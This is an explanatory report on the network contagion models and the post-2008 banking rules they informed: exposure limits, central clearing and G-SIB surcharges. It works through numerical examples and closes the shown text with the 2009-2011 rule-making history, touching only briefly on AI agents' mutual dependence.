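# Post-2008 structural financial rules based on network contagion models, and whether similar rules could govern AI agents

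## What contagion between banks is and what the three rules do

Financial contagion is the spread of failure or distress from one institution to others. Banks lend to one another, trade with one another and often own the same kinds of assets, so a loss at one can spread to many others. The best-known modern case is September 2008, when the American investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt and the insurer American International Group (AIG) nearly did. Over the following decade, regulators in the major economies adopted three rules with contagion in mind. They capped how much a bank may have at stake with any single counterparty (the other party to a loan or trade). They made standard derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, pass through clearing houses. They also required the banks whose failure would do the most damage to hold extra capital.

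### A small bank on paper

A hypothetical bank, Bank A, has $100 million in assets, nearly all of them loans. It owes $75 million to depositors and $20 million to other banks and investment funds. The remaining $5 million belongs to its shareholders and is its Tier 1 capital, the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses while the bank keeps operating. Because all of it is ordinary share capital, it also counts as common equity Tier 1 (CET1), the strictest measure of capital.

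Regulators compare a bank's capital with its risk-weighted assets, the total after multiplying each asset's value by a weight for its riskiness. The weights below are illustrative.

| What Bank A owns | $ million | Weight | Risk-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 22 | 0% | 0 |
| Home mortgages | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Loans to businesses | 28 | 100% | 28 |
| Loan to Bank B | 10 | 20% | 2 |
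| Total | 100 | | 50 |

Bank A's capital ratio is 5 divided by 50, or 10 percent, which looks comfortable. Its exposure to Bank B, the amount it loses if Bank B fails and repays nothing, is $10 million. If that happens, Bank A's assets drop to $90 million while its debts stay at $95 million. The shareholders lose their whole $5 million, Bank A fails, and the other $5 million of the loss falls on its creditors. If depositors are repaid first, as in many countries, the banks and funds that lent $20 million get back $15 million, assuming Bank A's remaining assets sell at full price. Suppose one of those lenders is Bank C, which lent $8 million and loses $2 million of it. If Bank C has less than $2 million of capital, it fails too, and the rest of its loss falls on its own creditors.

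The 10 percent ratio did not reveal the danger because the loan to Bank B added only $2 million to risk-weighted assets. At that ratio, Bank A held $0.2 million of capital against a possible loss of $10 million. The Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes the international minimum rules for banks, acknowledges in its *Large exposures* standard that the ordinary capital requirements implicitly assume a bank has infinitely many tiny loans, so that no single default matters. A bank with a strong capital ratio can therefore still fail because of one borrower, as the FSI's briefing for supervisors, *The treatment of large exposures in the Basel capital standards* (2018), notes.

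### Derivatives and credit default swaps

Banks are tied to each other through derivatives as well as loans. In an interest rate swap, one of the most common derivatives, one party might pay a fixed 3 percent a year on $100 million while the other pays the market rate. If the market rate is 4 percent, the second party pays the first a net $1 million that year. The $100 million, called the notional value, never changes hands, which is why the total notional value of derivatives is so much larger than the sums at risk. But a swap that is worth nothing to either party when they sign it may be worth several million dollars to one of them a year later, and that party then has an exposure to the other.

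A credit default swap works like insurance on a debt. The buyer pays a regular fee, and if the borrower named in the contract defaults, the seller covers the loss. Unlike with ordinary insurance, the buyer need not own the debt. A bank that buys this protection on a loan relies on the seller, rather than the borrower, to avoid a loss. AIG, a very large seller, had protected other institutions against losses on securities built from mortgages and similar loans. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the contracts required AIG to hand over more collateral whenever those securities lost value or its own financial condition worsened.

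### Four channels, and September 2008

Bank A's failure shows contagion through direct debts, which also hit Lehman's creditors on a much larger scale. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008 with more than 900,000 derivatives contracts open, and the first estimates put its creditors' losses at roughly $286 billion, according to Fleming and Sarkar's *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*. Later payouts seem to have been higher than those estimates implied. One creditor was the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that held $785 million of Lehman's debt and whose investors expected to get back a dollar for every dollar they put in. The fund's board valued that debt at zero and each share at 97 cents, according to a statement published by Crane Data, which tracks such funds.

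Fire sales spread losses among institutions that owe each other nothing. An institution that needs cash quickly sells for whatever it can get, the price drops, and everyone who holds the same asset at market value has to record a loss. If Bank A valued its mortgages that way, a fall of one eighth in their price would wipe out its capital even if no borrower had defaulted. After Lehman Brothers failed, money market funds had to sell assets to pay departing investors and found almost no buyers. A Federal Reserve economist told the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that, by some accounts, "the dealers weren't even picking up their phones" (*Crisis and Panic*).

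The withdrawal of funding is dangerous because banks borrow for short periods and lend for long ones. Bank A's $20 million from other institutions might fall due tomorrow, while its mortgages will take decades to pay off. AIG, an insurance company, had the same mismatch. Its life insurance subsidiaries lent out bonds, took cash as collateral, and invested much of it in mortgage-related securities that were hard to sell. McDonald and Paulson (2015) report in *AIG in Hindsight* that AIG paid out $5.2 billion on 15 September alone to borrowers who returned the bonds and wanted their cash back, and that such borrowers demanded $24 billion between 12 and 30 September. AIG could not sell its mortgage securities at prices it would accept. That December, a vehicle set up by the New York Fed bought the remaining securities, which had a face value of $39.3 billion, for $20.5 billion.

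The fourth channel is fear about who is exposed, which can do damage even where there is no exposure. After the Reserve Primary Fund cut its share price, investors also withdrew from funds that held no Lehman debt. This was generally known, since those funds had to report their holdings at least quarterly, but the inquiry found that people left because they expected others to leave first. In about a week investors took $285 billion out of the funds that buy private companies' debt, about 14 percent of the total, according to McGraw Hill's *Commercial Paper and the Financial Crisis*. There was similar fear about the credit default swaps written on Lehman. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, reported a year later that rumour had put the sellers' potential bill above $400 billion. The contracts on record totalled $72 billion. After netting, which sets off what two parties owe each other so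 that only the difference is at risk, the sellers owed about $5.2 billion, according to Finextra's *DTCC closes out Lehman bankruptcy*.

At AIG these channels operated together. Losses on mortgage securities led to demands for collateral and cash, which drained AIG's cash, and the prospect of failure brought more demands. Investors also believed that several of the largest banks had bought heavy protection from AIG. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for measuring and controlling large exposures* (2013) later gave this worry as an example of contagion through direct exposures. On 16 September the Federal Reserve (2008) authorised a loan of up to $85 billion, saying that a disorderly failure could add to "already significant levels of financial market fragility". AIG had about $50 billion of loans, credit lines and derivatives with banks. It also had some $20 billion of short-term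 debt outstanding in the markets, compared with Lehman's $5.7 billion or so. There was reason to be afraid, but because the rescue went ahead, nobody found out how far the losses would have spread, and McDonald and Paulson do not try to estimate it.

### The three rules

Large exposure limits restrict direct debts. Under the Basel standard, in force since 1 January 2019, a bank's exposures to one counterparty, or to a group of counterparties likely to fail together, may never exceed 25 percent of its Tier 1 capital. The cap is 15 percent between two global systemically important banks (G-SIBs, the banks officially listed each year as those whose failure would do the most damage). Governments are exempt. Under the 25 percent limit, Bank A could have lent Bank B at most $1.25 million, and after losing all of it would still have had $3.75 million of capital. To lend the full $10 million to other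 banks, it would have needed at least eight unconnected borrowers. Network models have examined whether a system with many small links is safer than one with a few large ones.

Mandatory central clearing changes who owes whom. When two firms trade a standard derivative, they must pass it to a central counterparty (CCP), a clearing house that becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so each firm has a claim on the clearing house instead of on the other firm. The clearing house nets each member's trades and collects collateral called margin. Variation margin covers losses already incurred, and initial margin covers possible future losses.

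Lehman's failure tested central clearing before it became compulsory. Lehman had 66,390 interest rate swap trades, with a total notional value of $9 trillion, at the London clearing house LCH.Clearnet. LCH.Clearnet's *$9 trillion Lehman OTC interest rate swap default successfully resolved* (2008) reports that traders seconded from member banks hedged the portfolio, members bid for it at auction, and the default was resolved by 3 October within the margin Lehman had posted. This is the clearing house's own account, but Fleming and Sarkar also found that counterparties in centrally cleared securities mostly got their money back, while many with uncleared derivatives lost heavily. The uncleared contracts also took years to settle, and Lehman's estate had settled only 6 percent of them by July 2009. The comparison slightly overstates the benefits of clearing, since clearing houses tend to take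 the contracts that are easiest to value and sell. It also doesn't show what would happen if a clearing house failed.

G-SIB surcharges apply to the banks at the centre. Regulators score large banks on size, ties to other institutions, how hard they would be to replace, complexity and cross-border business. Banks with higher scores go into higher buckets, which have larger CET1 requirements. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, named the first group in November 2011 and now publishes a list every year, according to its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). The list of 25 November 2026 has 29 banks, with JPMorgan Chase alone in the fourth bucket and none in the fifth, according to a Chinese press report, 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026). Banks in the lowest three buckets must hold extra capital equal to 1, 1.5 and 2 percent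 of risk-weighted assets, respectively. This year BNP Paribas moves up to 2 percent and Japan's MUFG drops to 1 percent, according to Walker's *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* (2026). For a bank the size of Bank A, a 1.5 percent surcharge would mean another $0.75 million of capital.

### Structural rules and two questions about them

In this report, a structural rule is a rule on who may depend on whom, how much, or through which hub, that can be applied without forecasting losses. To enforce the exposure limit, a supervisor needs the size of the exposure and the bank's Tier 1 capital. To enforce the clearing rule, a supervisor checks whether a trade went to a clearing house. Regulators set the surcharge using a score they calculate from the bank's reported figures. By contrast, a rule that sets the capital for a mortgage book from each borrower's estimated chance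 of default does need a forecast. That can work because lenders have records of millions of past mortgages, but cascades among the largest banks are too rare for anyone to estimate their size in the same way. The surcharge fits the definition least well because it requires some banks to hold more capital without changing the links between banks, but a bank's place in the system is what triggers it.

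Regulators had to choose the 25 percent and 1.5 percent figures, and decide that such rules were worth their cost, when nobody could estimate the losses the rules were meant to prevent. Banks had certainly failed through lending too much to one customer; the Basel Committee's 2013 paper cites Johnson Matthey Bankers, in Britain in 1984. There is less evidence that failure spreads from bank to bank through loans. *Too Interconnected to Fail*, Hüser's 2015 survey of the research, reports that no one has ever observed a bank failing because of losses on loans to other banks, and that most simulations on real data find little potential for it. Hüser adds that governments may have stepped in before such failures could happen, and that fear of direct losses can start a run or a fire sale even if the losses themselves would have been bearable. These arguments suggest that the danger exists, but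 they don't show how large it is.

The other question is how to tell whether the rules worked. Smaller exposures and more cleared trades would show that banks had complied, but not necessarily that the system was safer. Years without another Lehman would also be weak evidence, because such crises were rare before the rules, other reforms arrived at the same time, and central banks have continued to intervene when markets seize up. Both questions apply equally to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions with tools or on accounts. These agents increasingly depend on one another and on the same few suppliers, and for them too, nobody has a model fitted to data of how far a failure would spread.

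## What the stylized network models show

Supervisors had no series of past cascades from which to estimate the size of the next one, so economists studied contagion by modeling failures among hypothetical banks. These stylized models are deliberately simple, and they show the direction of an effect, not its size in a real system. They differ in why the banks owe one another money and in what sets off the contagion, but most were built to examine how the pattern of debts between banks changes the number that fail.

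### Working out who can pay whom

In the earlier example the loss ran one way. Bank B failed, Bank A could not collect its loan, and Bank C lost part of what it had lent to A. In a real market C may also owe money to B. What B can pay then depends on what C can pay, which depends on A, which depends on B again. Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe published a way to solve this circle in 2001, and central banks have since applied it to their own banking systems. Each bank pays the smaller of what it owes and what it has, and what it has includes whatever it receives from the other banks. Feinstein, Pang and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity of the Eisenberg-Noe clearing vector to individual interbank liabilities*, write this as one equation per bank. In slightly different notation it is:

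pᵢ = min( Lᵢ , xᵢ + Σⱼ sⱼᵢ pⱼ )

Here pᵢ is what bank i actually pays, Lᵢ is its total debt, xᵢ is the value of its assets outside the interbank market, and sⱼᵢ is the share of bank j's debt that j owes to i. A failed bank pays all its creditors the same proportion of what it owes them. The solution is a set of payments that satisfies every equation at once.

Feinstein and colleagues give an example with four banks. Bank 1 has no outside assets, and the other three have 2 each. Bank 1 owes 7 to Bank 2 and 1 each to Banks 3 and 4. Bank 2 owes 3 to each of the others, while Banks 3 and 4 owe 1 to each of the others. If the other banks pay in full, Bank 1 receives 5 but owes 9, so it can pay only 5. Bank 2 then gets about 3.9 from Bank 1 instead of 7, which leaves it with 7.9 against debts of 9, so it fails too. Each bank's shortfall reduces what the other can pay, until Bank 1 pays a total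 of 4.5 and Bank 2 pays 7.5. Banks 3 and 4 pay in full. If Bank 1 had paid its debts in full, Bank 2 would have had 11 and survived.

A solution always exists and is almost always unique, which *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) proves for a more general version of the model. In one exception, two banks owe each other the same sum and each has just enough cash for its depositors. If both pay, both are solvent, but if each waits for the other, both default.

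The equation has two weaknesses as a forecasting tool. It assumes that bankruptcy costs nothing and that nobody sells assets in a hurry, so it moves losses around without adding to them. Later researchers added bankruptcy costs, fire sales and debts that fall due at different times. The equation also needs a full table of who owes what to whom, which supervisors rarely have. Feinstein and colleagues altered the entries in such a table for European banks and found that payments could change so much that a supervisor would underestimate contagion, even when the same banks failed. Battiston, Caldarelli and colleagues (2016) likewise show in *The price of complexity in financial networks* that small errors about the contracts can produce large errors in the estimated probability of a systemic default.

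### Four banks and three networks

The rule is enough to show why the pattern of debts matters. In an example with four banks, A, B, C and D, each owes the others 30 in total and is owed 30 by them. Each also has outside assets worth 12 more than its deposits, and this difference is its initial capital. When a bank fails, depositors are paid before other banks, so losses fall first on shareholders and then on interbank creditors. No bank may net what it owes another bank against what that bank owes it.

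Bank A's outside assets now lose 45 in value. That wipes out its capital, and even if the other banks pay A everything they owe, A is still 3 short of repaying its depositors. It therefore pays the other banks nothing.

In a complete network, every bank owes 10 to each of the others. If A fails and repays nothing, B, C and D each lose 10 and survive with 2 of capital left.

In a ring, A owes 30 to B, B owes 30 to C, C owes 30 to D, and D owes 30 to A. If A fails and pays nothing, B loses 30. B has capital of only 12, so it fails too and pays C 12 of the 30 it owes. C then loses 18, which is 6 more than its capital, so it also fails and pays D 24. D loses 6 and survives.

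In a network of pairs, A and B owe each other 30, and so do C and D. If B fails, C and D are unaffected.

If capital is 8 instead, the same loss makes B, C and D all fail in the ring, with shortfalls of 22, 14 and 6 respectively. All three also fail in the complete network, because each loses 10 on A, which is more than its capital. They then lose on one another too, and each pays 24 of the 30 it owes. In the pairs, B fails and C and D are again untouched.

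| Network | Further failures, capital 12 | Loss to A's depositors | Further failures, capital 8 | Loss to A's depositors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| Ring | 2 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| Pairs | 1 | 21 | 1 | 29 |

The complete network goes from best to joint worst when each bank has capital of 8 instead of 12. A imposes a total loss of 30 on the other three banks, and the complete network splits it evenly, so each loses 10. Each can absorb that loss with capital of 12 but not with capital of 8.

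This can happen without any change in capital. Suppose capital stays at 12 but two banks, rather than one, suffer the loss of 45. In the complete network, the two remaining banks each lose 20 and fail. In the paired network, no other bank fails if the two stricken banks are partners, but both of the others fail if they are not. A regulator choosing the safest network would therefore need to know the size of the shock in advance.

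### Why banks would build such networks

That example takes the debts as given. *Financial Contagion* (Allen and Gale, 2000) explains why banks would have them, starting from depositors who want their money early, and arrives at the same three networks.

Their model has four regions, each with its own banks. Some depositors need cash soon and others can wait. A bank can keep money in cash or put it into long-term investments, which pay well at the end but lose much of their value if sold early. In normal times, two regions have many early withdrawals while the other two have few, and the total never changes. Banks therefore place deposits with one another, so that a region with many withdrawals can draw on a region with few. This works equally well in all three networks.

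Then one region gets slightly more early withdrawals than usual, with nothing elsewhere to offset them and no spare cash in the system. After its own cash, a bank's cheapest source of money is its deposits at other banks, so every bank withdraws from the others. These withdrawals cancel out, and the region in trouble gets no extra cash. It has to sell long-term investments at a loss, but it can't sell too many, because the patient depositors will run too if waiting no longer pays. Allen and Gale call the most a bank can raise this way without causing a run its buffer.

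In an invented example, each region's bank has 100 depositors who put in $1 each. The bank keeps $55 in cash and invests $45. The investment grows by 50% if held but sells for only 40 cents on the dollar if sold early. The bank promises $1.10 to anyone who withdraws early and $1.35 to anyone who waits. Normally 50 depositors withdraw early, and the cash covers them exactly.

This time 55 people withdraw early in region A, so the bank needs another $5.50. To keep the other 45 from running, it must be able to pay them at least $1.10 each later, or $49.50 in total, so it has to keep $33 of its investments. Selling the remaining $12 raises only $4.80, which is less than it needs, so the depositors run and the bank has to sell everything.

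What happens next depends on the network:

- In a ring, each bank has $20 on deposit at the next one. Bank A's cash, its investments sold early and its own deposit at B come to $95, which 120 dollars' worth of depositors share at 79 cents instead of $1.10. The bank in region D had $20 there and loses $6.20. Its buffer is $3.30, so it fails. The loss grows at every step and all four banks fail, with depositors getting 73 cents on the dollar.
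- In a complete network, each bank has $10 at each of the others. A's failure costs the other three about $2.85 each, which is inside their buffers. Nobody else fails.
- In pairs, A brings down its partner and the trouble stops there.

Allen and Gale concluded that the damage does not simply rise or fall as a network becomes less complete. They also pointed out that banks free to place deposits anywhere might still settle into a ring, and in normal times they would see no sign that this was a mistake. People who cite the paper for "more links are safer" tend to leave out this second point.

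Allen and Gale also considered a version in which banks hold no deposits with each other and instead lend to each other when a shortage occurs. In their model, this would stop the contagion but not save region A, because the interest rate would rise to match the cost of selling investments early.

The biggest simplification is that the banks treat the extra withdrawals as impossible, so none of them prepares. Allen and Gale did not think their results depended on this, but they did not work out the general case in which banks expect a crisis. They also left out currency crises and panics caused by poor information, so the model omits the fear about who is exposed, which did so much harm in 2008. They did not mean the model to describe any particular episode, but thought it most closely matched the American banking panics of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

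### Where the safest network changes

Allen and Gale's initial shock was small. Fifteen years later Acemoglu and colleagues worked out what happens as it grows. Their banks have the same order of repayment as the four banks above, with depositors and other senior creditors ahead of other banks. Each of the n banks normally earns a and owes v to its senior creditors, so it has a − v to spare. One bank then suffers a loss of ε. The turning point is

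ε* = n(a − v)

which is the spare money of the whole system added together. For losses below ε*, the complete network is the safest of all and the ring the most dangerous. For losses above it, the complete network is as bad as the ring, and both do worse than a network made of groups with few ties between them. The result also requires the debts between banks to be large enough, since banks that owe each other very little can't pass on much of a loss.

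For the four banks, the turning point ε* is 48 when capital is 12 and 32 when capital is 8, so Bank A's loss of 45 is below it in the first case and above it in the second. If several banks suffer losses at once, the turning point for each loss is divided by the number of losses. Moderate losses at many banks can therefore have the same effect as one very large loss.

Other banks' spare money can absorb a loss, and so can the failed bank's senior creditors. The pairs protect C and D in the second way. The table shows that with capital of 12, A's depositors lose 21 in the pairs and only 3 in the other networks. Acemoglu and colleagues still judge a network mainly by how many banks fail, because each failing bank has to abandon a long-term project whose returns are lost to everybody, while losses on debts only move money from one party to another. That is reasonable inside the model, but a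 government that insures deposits would also care about the depositors' losses.

Acemoglu and colleagues also worked out which banks are in most danger from a given failure. They give the failed bank a distance of 0, and every other bank a distance of 1 plus the average distance of the banks that owe it money, weighted by how much each owes. In the complete network, B, C and D are all at distance 3 from A. In the ring they are at 1, 2 and 3. In the pairs, B is at 1, and C and D are infinitely far away because no chain of debts leads to them. In these four-bank networks, a bank fails if its distance is less than its interbank debt divided by its capital. That cut-off is 2.5 when capital is 12 and 3.75 when capital is 8, and it gives every count of failures in the table. The most dangerous bank is the one closest to all the others by this measure, and the paper warns that standard measures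 of how central a bank is may pick out a different one.

They also find that spreading a bank's debts more evenly does not always help, even when the loss is small. In a ring where each bank has two neighbours, a failing bank that owes both the same amount may cause both to fail narrowly, while a slightly uneven split would cause only one to fail. They also find that when banks can recover some money by selling part of their projects, the complete network shifts gradually from safest to most dangerous as losses grow. In a middle range of losses, it is still safer than the ring, but towards the upper end of that range a network of loosely tied groups can be safer than both.

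These results supported a conjecture that Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England made in a 2009 speech, that dense connections are "robust-yet-fragile". But they don't cover every channel of contagion. The 2015 paper takes the loans between banks as given and leaves out falling market prices and panic.

### Rare failures that spread widely

Four banks are too few to show how often an initial failure spreads. In *Contagion in financial networks*, Gai and Kapadia (2010) modeled networks of arbitrary structure and distinguished the probability of contagion from its extent. In their model, links form at random, and each bank spreads its interbank lending evenly across its borrowers.

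Suppose a bank has assets of 100, including 20 lent to other banks, and capital of 4. If it has lent equally to four banks, each owes it 5, so one default makes it insolvent. With eight borrowers, each owes it 2.5, and it takes two defaults. With twenty, each owes it 1, and it takes five.

If banks have very few lending links, a failure soon runs out of banks to reach. If they have a handful each, many can't survive a single default, and a failure can spread from one of these banks to the next. If they have many links, each loan is small enough that hardly any bank fails because of a single default, so the first failure usually goes no further. Occasionally, though, the early failures are close together in the network, and some banks have two or three failed borrowers at once. Those banks fail too, and the many small loans that protected banks from a single failure now expose every bank to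 several defaults.

Contagion can be very unlikely and still reach almost the whole system if it happens. It gets worse when failing banks have to sell assets and the prices of those assets fall. The literature summary in *Information Loss in Scalar Monetary Aggregation* (2026) still treats it as standard that contagion is rare but severe, and that its likelihood does not simply rise or fall with the number of links.

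Gai and Kapadia argue that the financial system's survival of some fairly large shocks before 2007 was not a reliable sign of safety, because two shocks of the same size can have very different effects depending on where in the network they land. For the same reason, calm years after a reform are not reliable evidence that the system is safe.

Real interbank markets differ from random, ring and complete networks. Hüser reports that they are sparse. A small core of banks lend to each other and to many smaller banks, which hardly lend to one another. Some studies find that the number of links per bank follows a pattern in which the system withstands the failure of a random bank but may collapse if one of the few hubs fails. It is unsettled whether real markets fit that pattern closely.

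### Large banks and lost confidence

*Size and complexity in model financial systems* (Arinaminpathy, Kapadia and May, 2012) presents a model of a banking system with hubs. Nimalan Arinaminpathy was an epidemiologist and Robert May an ecologist, and the model draws on the study of infectious disease and ecosystems. Banks in the model can harm each other through unpaid debts, falling asset prices and cash hoarding, which means refusing to renew loans to one another. All three affect a general level of confidence, and banks hoard more as it falls. A bank that protects itself by cutting off its neighbours makes things worse for them, whereas a patient in quarantine protects other people.

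The main version of the model has 200 banks, 8 of them large. The researchers made a randomly chosen bank fail and counted the failures that followed. According to Princeton University's *In financial ecosystems, big banks trample economic habitats and spread fiscal disease* (2012), the failure of a large bank brought down the whole system in more than 16 percent of cases. The failure of a small bank never did, and it caused more than three other failures in less than 2 percent of cases. Another version had three giant banks, each 250 times the size of a small one. Together they held about 79 percent of all assets, the same share as the largest 1.4 percent of American banks in early 2011. The failure of a giant bank did even more damage in this version, while the failure of small banks had little effect until all of them had failed.

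In this model, a large bank's importance grows faster than its size, because its failure hurts its creditors and also reduces confidence among everyone else. Setting higher capital requirements for large banks than for small ones made the system more resilient. Large banks allowed to hold twice as many types of asset survived longer, but their failures could spread damage further.

The simulation supports ranking large banks above small ones, and the claim that a bank twice as large can do more than twice the damage. It gives no reason to prefer an extra 1 percent of capital to an extra 3 percent. The 16 percent figure is not an estimate for any real country, because it depends on the strength of the confidence effect, which nobody had measured. Kapadia said that the models "aren't set up to make quantitative estimates".

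### Which results hold across the models

| Result | Does it hold across the models? |
|---|---|
| A bank passes on the losses that its capital or buffer cannot absorb | Yes. The threshold has a different form in each model, but every model has one |
| Larger debts between banks, with the same capital, spread failure further | Yes, where researchers tested it. Acemoglu and colleagues prove it for any pattern of debts among banks of equal size, and Allen and Gale found that larger deposits between banks worsened contagion |
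| A few large, central banks do most of the damage | Yes, in the models that have such banks. Hüser reports it as a general finding |
| Extra capital at those banks helps | Yes in Arinaminpathy and colleagues. The models with identical banks cannot test it |
| Separating banks into groups limits the damage | For large shocks only. For small ones it can cost a bank that a complete network would have saved |
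| More links make the system safer | No general answer |
| Spreading debts more evenly makes the system safer | Usually for small shocks, with exceptions, and not for large ones |

Hüser found no consensus on whether a complete network dampens or feeds contagion, and attributed this to researchers assuming very different networks and shocks. In the simulated economy of *Bankruptcy Cascades in Interbank Markets*, for example, more links between banks produced larger cascades. Higher reserves reduced the cascades, but also reduced credit for companies.

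The first row of the table shows a better reason to limit large exposures than the common argument that many small links are safer than a few large ones, which the models support only under some conditions. If no exposure may exceed 25 percent of a bank's capital, at least four unconnected borrowers must fail and repay nothing before the bank's capital is gone, whatever the rest of the network looks like. The limit therefore protects a bank against up to three such failures. It offers much less protection when many banks are in trouble together, or when losses come from falling prices rather than unpaid loans.

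The models also suggest a reason to have rules at all. In a 2013 working paper with the same title, Acemoglu and colleagues let banks choose their own lending. The banks considered how their failure would affect their immediate creditors but ignored the effect on everyone else. Choices that made sense for each bank and its creditors could therefore make the whole network too fragile.

### How banks might respond to the rules

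Most of the models fix the network of debts and then make a bank fail. Their largest gap is that they leave out how a rule will change the debts banks choose. Hüser's list of what the field still needed included models of how banks react to shocks and to changes in regulation.

In the four-bank example, a higher capital requirement can fail to stop contagion if the banks respond by lending more to one another. In the complete network, when each bank has capital of 8 and interbank debts of 30, A's failure brings down the other three. If a regulator raises the capital requirement to 12, they survive. But if the banks treat the extra capital as room to do more business and raise their interbank debts by half, to 45, each of the other three has 15 at stake with A. That exceeds their capital of 12, so all three fail again if A repays nothing.

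Banks might instead lend less to each other to avoid the cost of the extra capital, which would make the system safer than the regulator expected, at least against unpaid debts. Or they might do the same business through investment funds that the rule does not cover, so the exposures reported to the supervisor would fall while the risk moved elsewhere. A model in which the debts are already in place when the first bank fails cannot be used to predict which of these would happen.

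## How network reasoning entered the rule-making of 2009 to 2011

Regulators made the main decisions on clearing houses and capital surcharges within about three years of Lehman's failure, and the US Congress also ordered limits on large exposures in that period. Economists wrote some of the network models before this period and others while regulators were drafting the rules. The public record shows which reasons officials gave and in what order, but not which reasons persuaded them. It does rule out the simplest account, that researchers first found networks to be fragile and regulators then acted on the finding.

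### Haldane's speech of April 2009

The clearest link between the models and the regulators is Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability. He gave the speech *Rethinking the financial network* to a student association in Amsterdam on 28 April 2009. The models he cited included drafts by economists at the Bank, such as Gai and Kapadia's paper on rare but widespread contagion.

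Haldane began with two panics, over SARS and over the failure of Lehman. SARS, a respiratory disease, infected about 8,000 people and killed fewer than 1,000, but fear of it cut hotel occupancy in Hong Kong from over 80 percent to under 15 percent. Sellers of credit default swaps on Lehman paid out only about $5 billion net, yet the International Monetary Fund later cut its forecast of global growth in 2009 by more than five percentage points. In both cases, people's reactions to a modest event did enormous damage. The comparison somewhat understates Lehman's direct losses, because the $5 billion leaves out its ordinary creditors, who lost many times as much.

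Haldane thought finance was repeating a mistake that ecologists had made a generation earlier. In the 1950s, ecologists thought that ecosystems with many interacting species were the most stable. From the 1970s, better models and the clearance of tropical rainforests persuaded them that complex systems could be fragile. Haldane's evidence was data on cross-border investment among 18 countries, where the links grew roughly sixfold between 1985 and 2005. From this he inferred that links between banks had probably grown in a similar way. He also described a network dominated by a few hubs, although its skewness in his own table fell from 7.4 to 3.1 over the twenty years, meaning it had become less lopsided by that measure.

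He also worried that banks had grown alike. They had copied one another's businesses and risk models, partly because the international capital rules encouraged it. He compared them to coastal ecosystems, where about 10 percent of fish species had collapsed in the most diverse ones and about 60 percent in the least diverse ones.

The first of his three proposals was to map the network. Supervisors collected data on each bank but little on the links between them, which he compared to assessing an electricity grid with data on the power stations and none on the power lines. He suggested starting from one institution and following its debts outward. He thought few of the largest banks would have been more than two or three steps from AIG in early 2007, so this method might have exposed the danger there. He also wanted officials to publish what they learned, as the World Health Organization had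 during SARS.

Another proposal was to regulate the "super-spreaders". For several diseases, about 20 percent of people cause about 80 percent of the spread, so vaccinating those people works much better than vaccinating at random. Haldane said that "Basel vaccinated the naturally immune at the expense of the contagious." He plotted the capital ratios of large global banks against their size and found essentially no relationship. When he used a simpler ratio of capital to total assets, the biggest banks had, if anything, the lowest ratios.

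Finally, he proposed restructuring the network, and illustrated the idea with a parable by the economist Herbert Simon. Two watchmakers each build watches of 1,000 parts, with a 1 percent chance of interruption at every part. One must start again after each interruption and finishes about 44 watches in a million attempts. The other builds stable units of ten parts and loses very little work when interrupted. Haldane's main recommendation for the restructuring was to send far more trades through central counterparties, which would replace a long chain of unknown debts with a single link.

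The parable does not fit the recommendation very well. It illustrates the advantage of building systems from separable parts, whereas a clearing house ties all its members to one hub. Haldane had warned earlier in the speech that networks with large hubs are vulnerable when a hub is hit. He dealt with this by assuming that the clearing house would be impregnable.

### The two papers of 2011

Haldane developed the argument with Robert May, an ecologist who had helped overturn the older view that complexity makes ecosystems stable. Their paper *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, published in *Nature* on 20 January 2011, used what they called "deliberately oversimplified" models to support higher capital and liquidity requirements to protect the whole system. They noted that today's ecosystems have survived a very long evolution, while finance is recent and governments have constantly shaped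 it.

They also illustrated the worry about uniformity with a small calculation. It has five banks and five kinds of asset, and each asset has a 1 in 100 chance of falling far enough to ruin a bank that holds nothing else. If each bank holds a different asset, all five fail together once in ten billion cases. If every bank holds a fifth of each asset, each bank is far less likely to fail, but when one fails they all do, and all five fail together about 26 times as often as in the first case. The chance is still tiny because the calculation treats the assets' falls as unrelated.

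Gai, Haldane and Kapadia (2011), in *Complexity, Concentration and Contagion*, came closest to testing a rule. They simulated 250 banks that withdraw their loans to one another when they run short of cash. In one test, every bank had to keep 3.5 percent of its assets in a form it could turn into cash at once. In another, each bank had to keep 2 percent plus a tenth of its loans to other banks. The average was still 3.5 percent, but the most connected banks held more. The second rule made contagion rarer and less extensive.

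This directly supports treating the banks at the centre of a network more strictly, at least in a model. But the test concerned cash, while the surcharge regulators adopted later that year was in capital. Gai, Haldane and Kapadia also called clearing houses a "double-edged sword", because they would move the concentration of risk from the largest banks to the clearing house without removing it. They wanted to fit the model to data, but said too little information existed on the loans between banks.

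### What the officials decided

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2008 | A US group of financial regulators sets out plans for derivatives markets, including central clearing of credit default swaps |
| April 2009 | Haldane gives the Amsterdam speech |
| September 2009 | G20 leaders, meeting in Pittsburgh, commit to clearing all standardised derivatives centrally by the end of 2012 |
| July 2010 | The Dodd-Frank Act becomes law in the United States, with a clearing requirement, limits on exposures between large institutions and stricter standards for the largest banks |
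| November 2010 | Gai, Haldane and Kapadia present their paper at a conference |
| January 2011 | Haldane and May publish in *Nature* |
| November 2011 | The Basel Committee issues the first G-SIB framework, and the Financial Stability Board names the first banks |

When Haldane spoke in Amsterdam, he mentioned that officials were already working on clearing houses for credit default swaps and that the American and Swiss authorities had announced plans for tighter rules on systemically important firms. Ten days later, in his Chicago speech *Small Lessons from a Big Crisis* (2009), he welcomed a US proposal to extend clearing to all standardised derivatives and added that no country yet had a working framework for the largest firms.

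Officials had also worried about connections between firms without relying on network theory. *Network-Sensitive Financial Regulation*, by the legal scholars Enriques, Romano and Wetzer, quotes Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, defending the rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008. He told Congress that the financial system was "extremely complex and interconnected" and that a sudden failure could have cast doubt on thousands of the bank's counterparties. Officials could reach that conclusion from one firm's contracts, without a network model.

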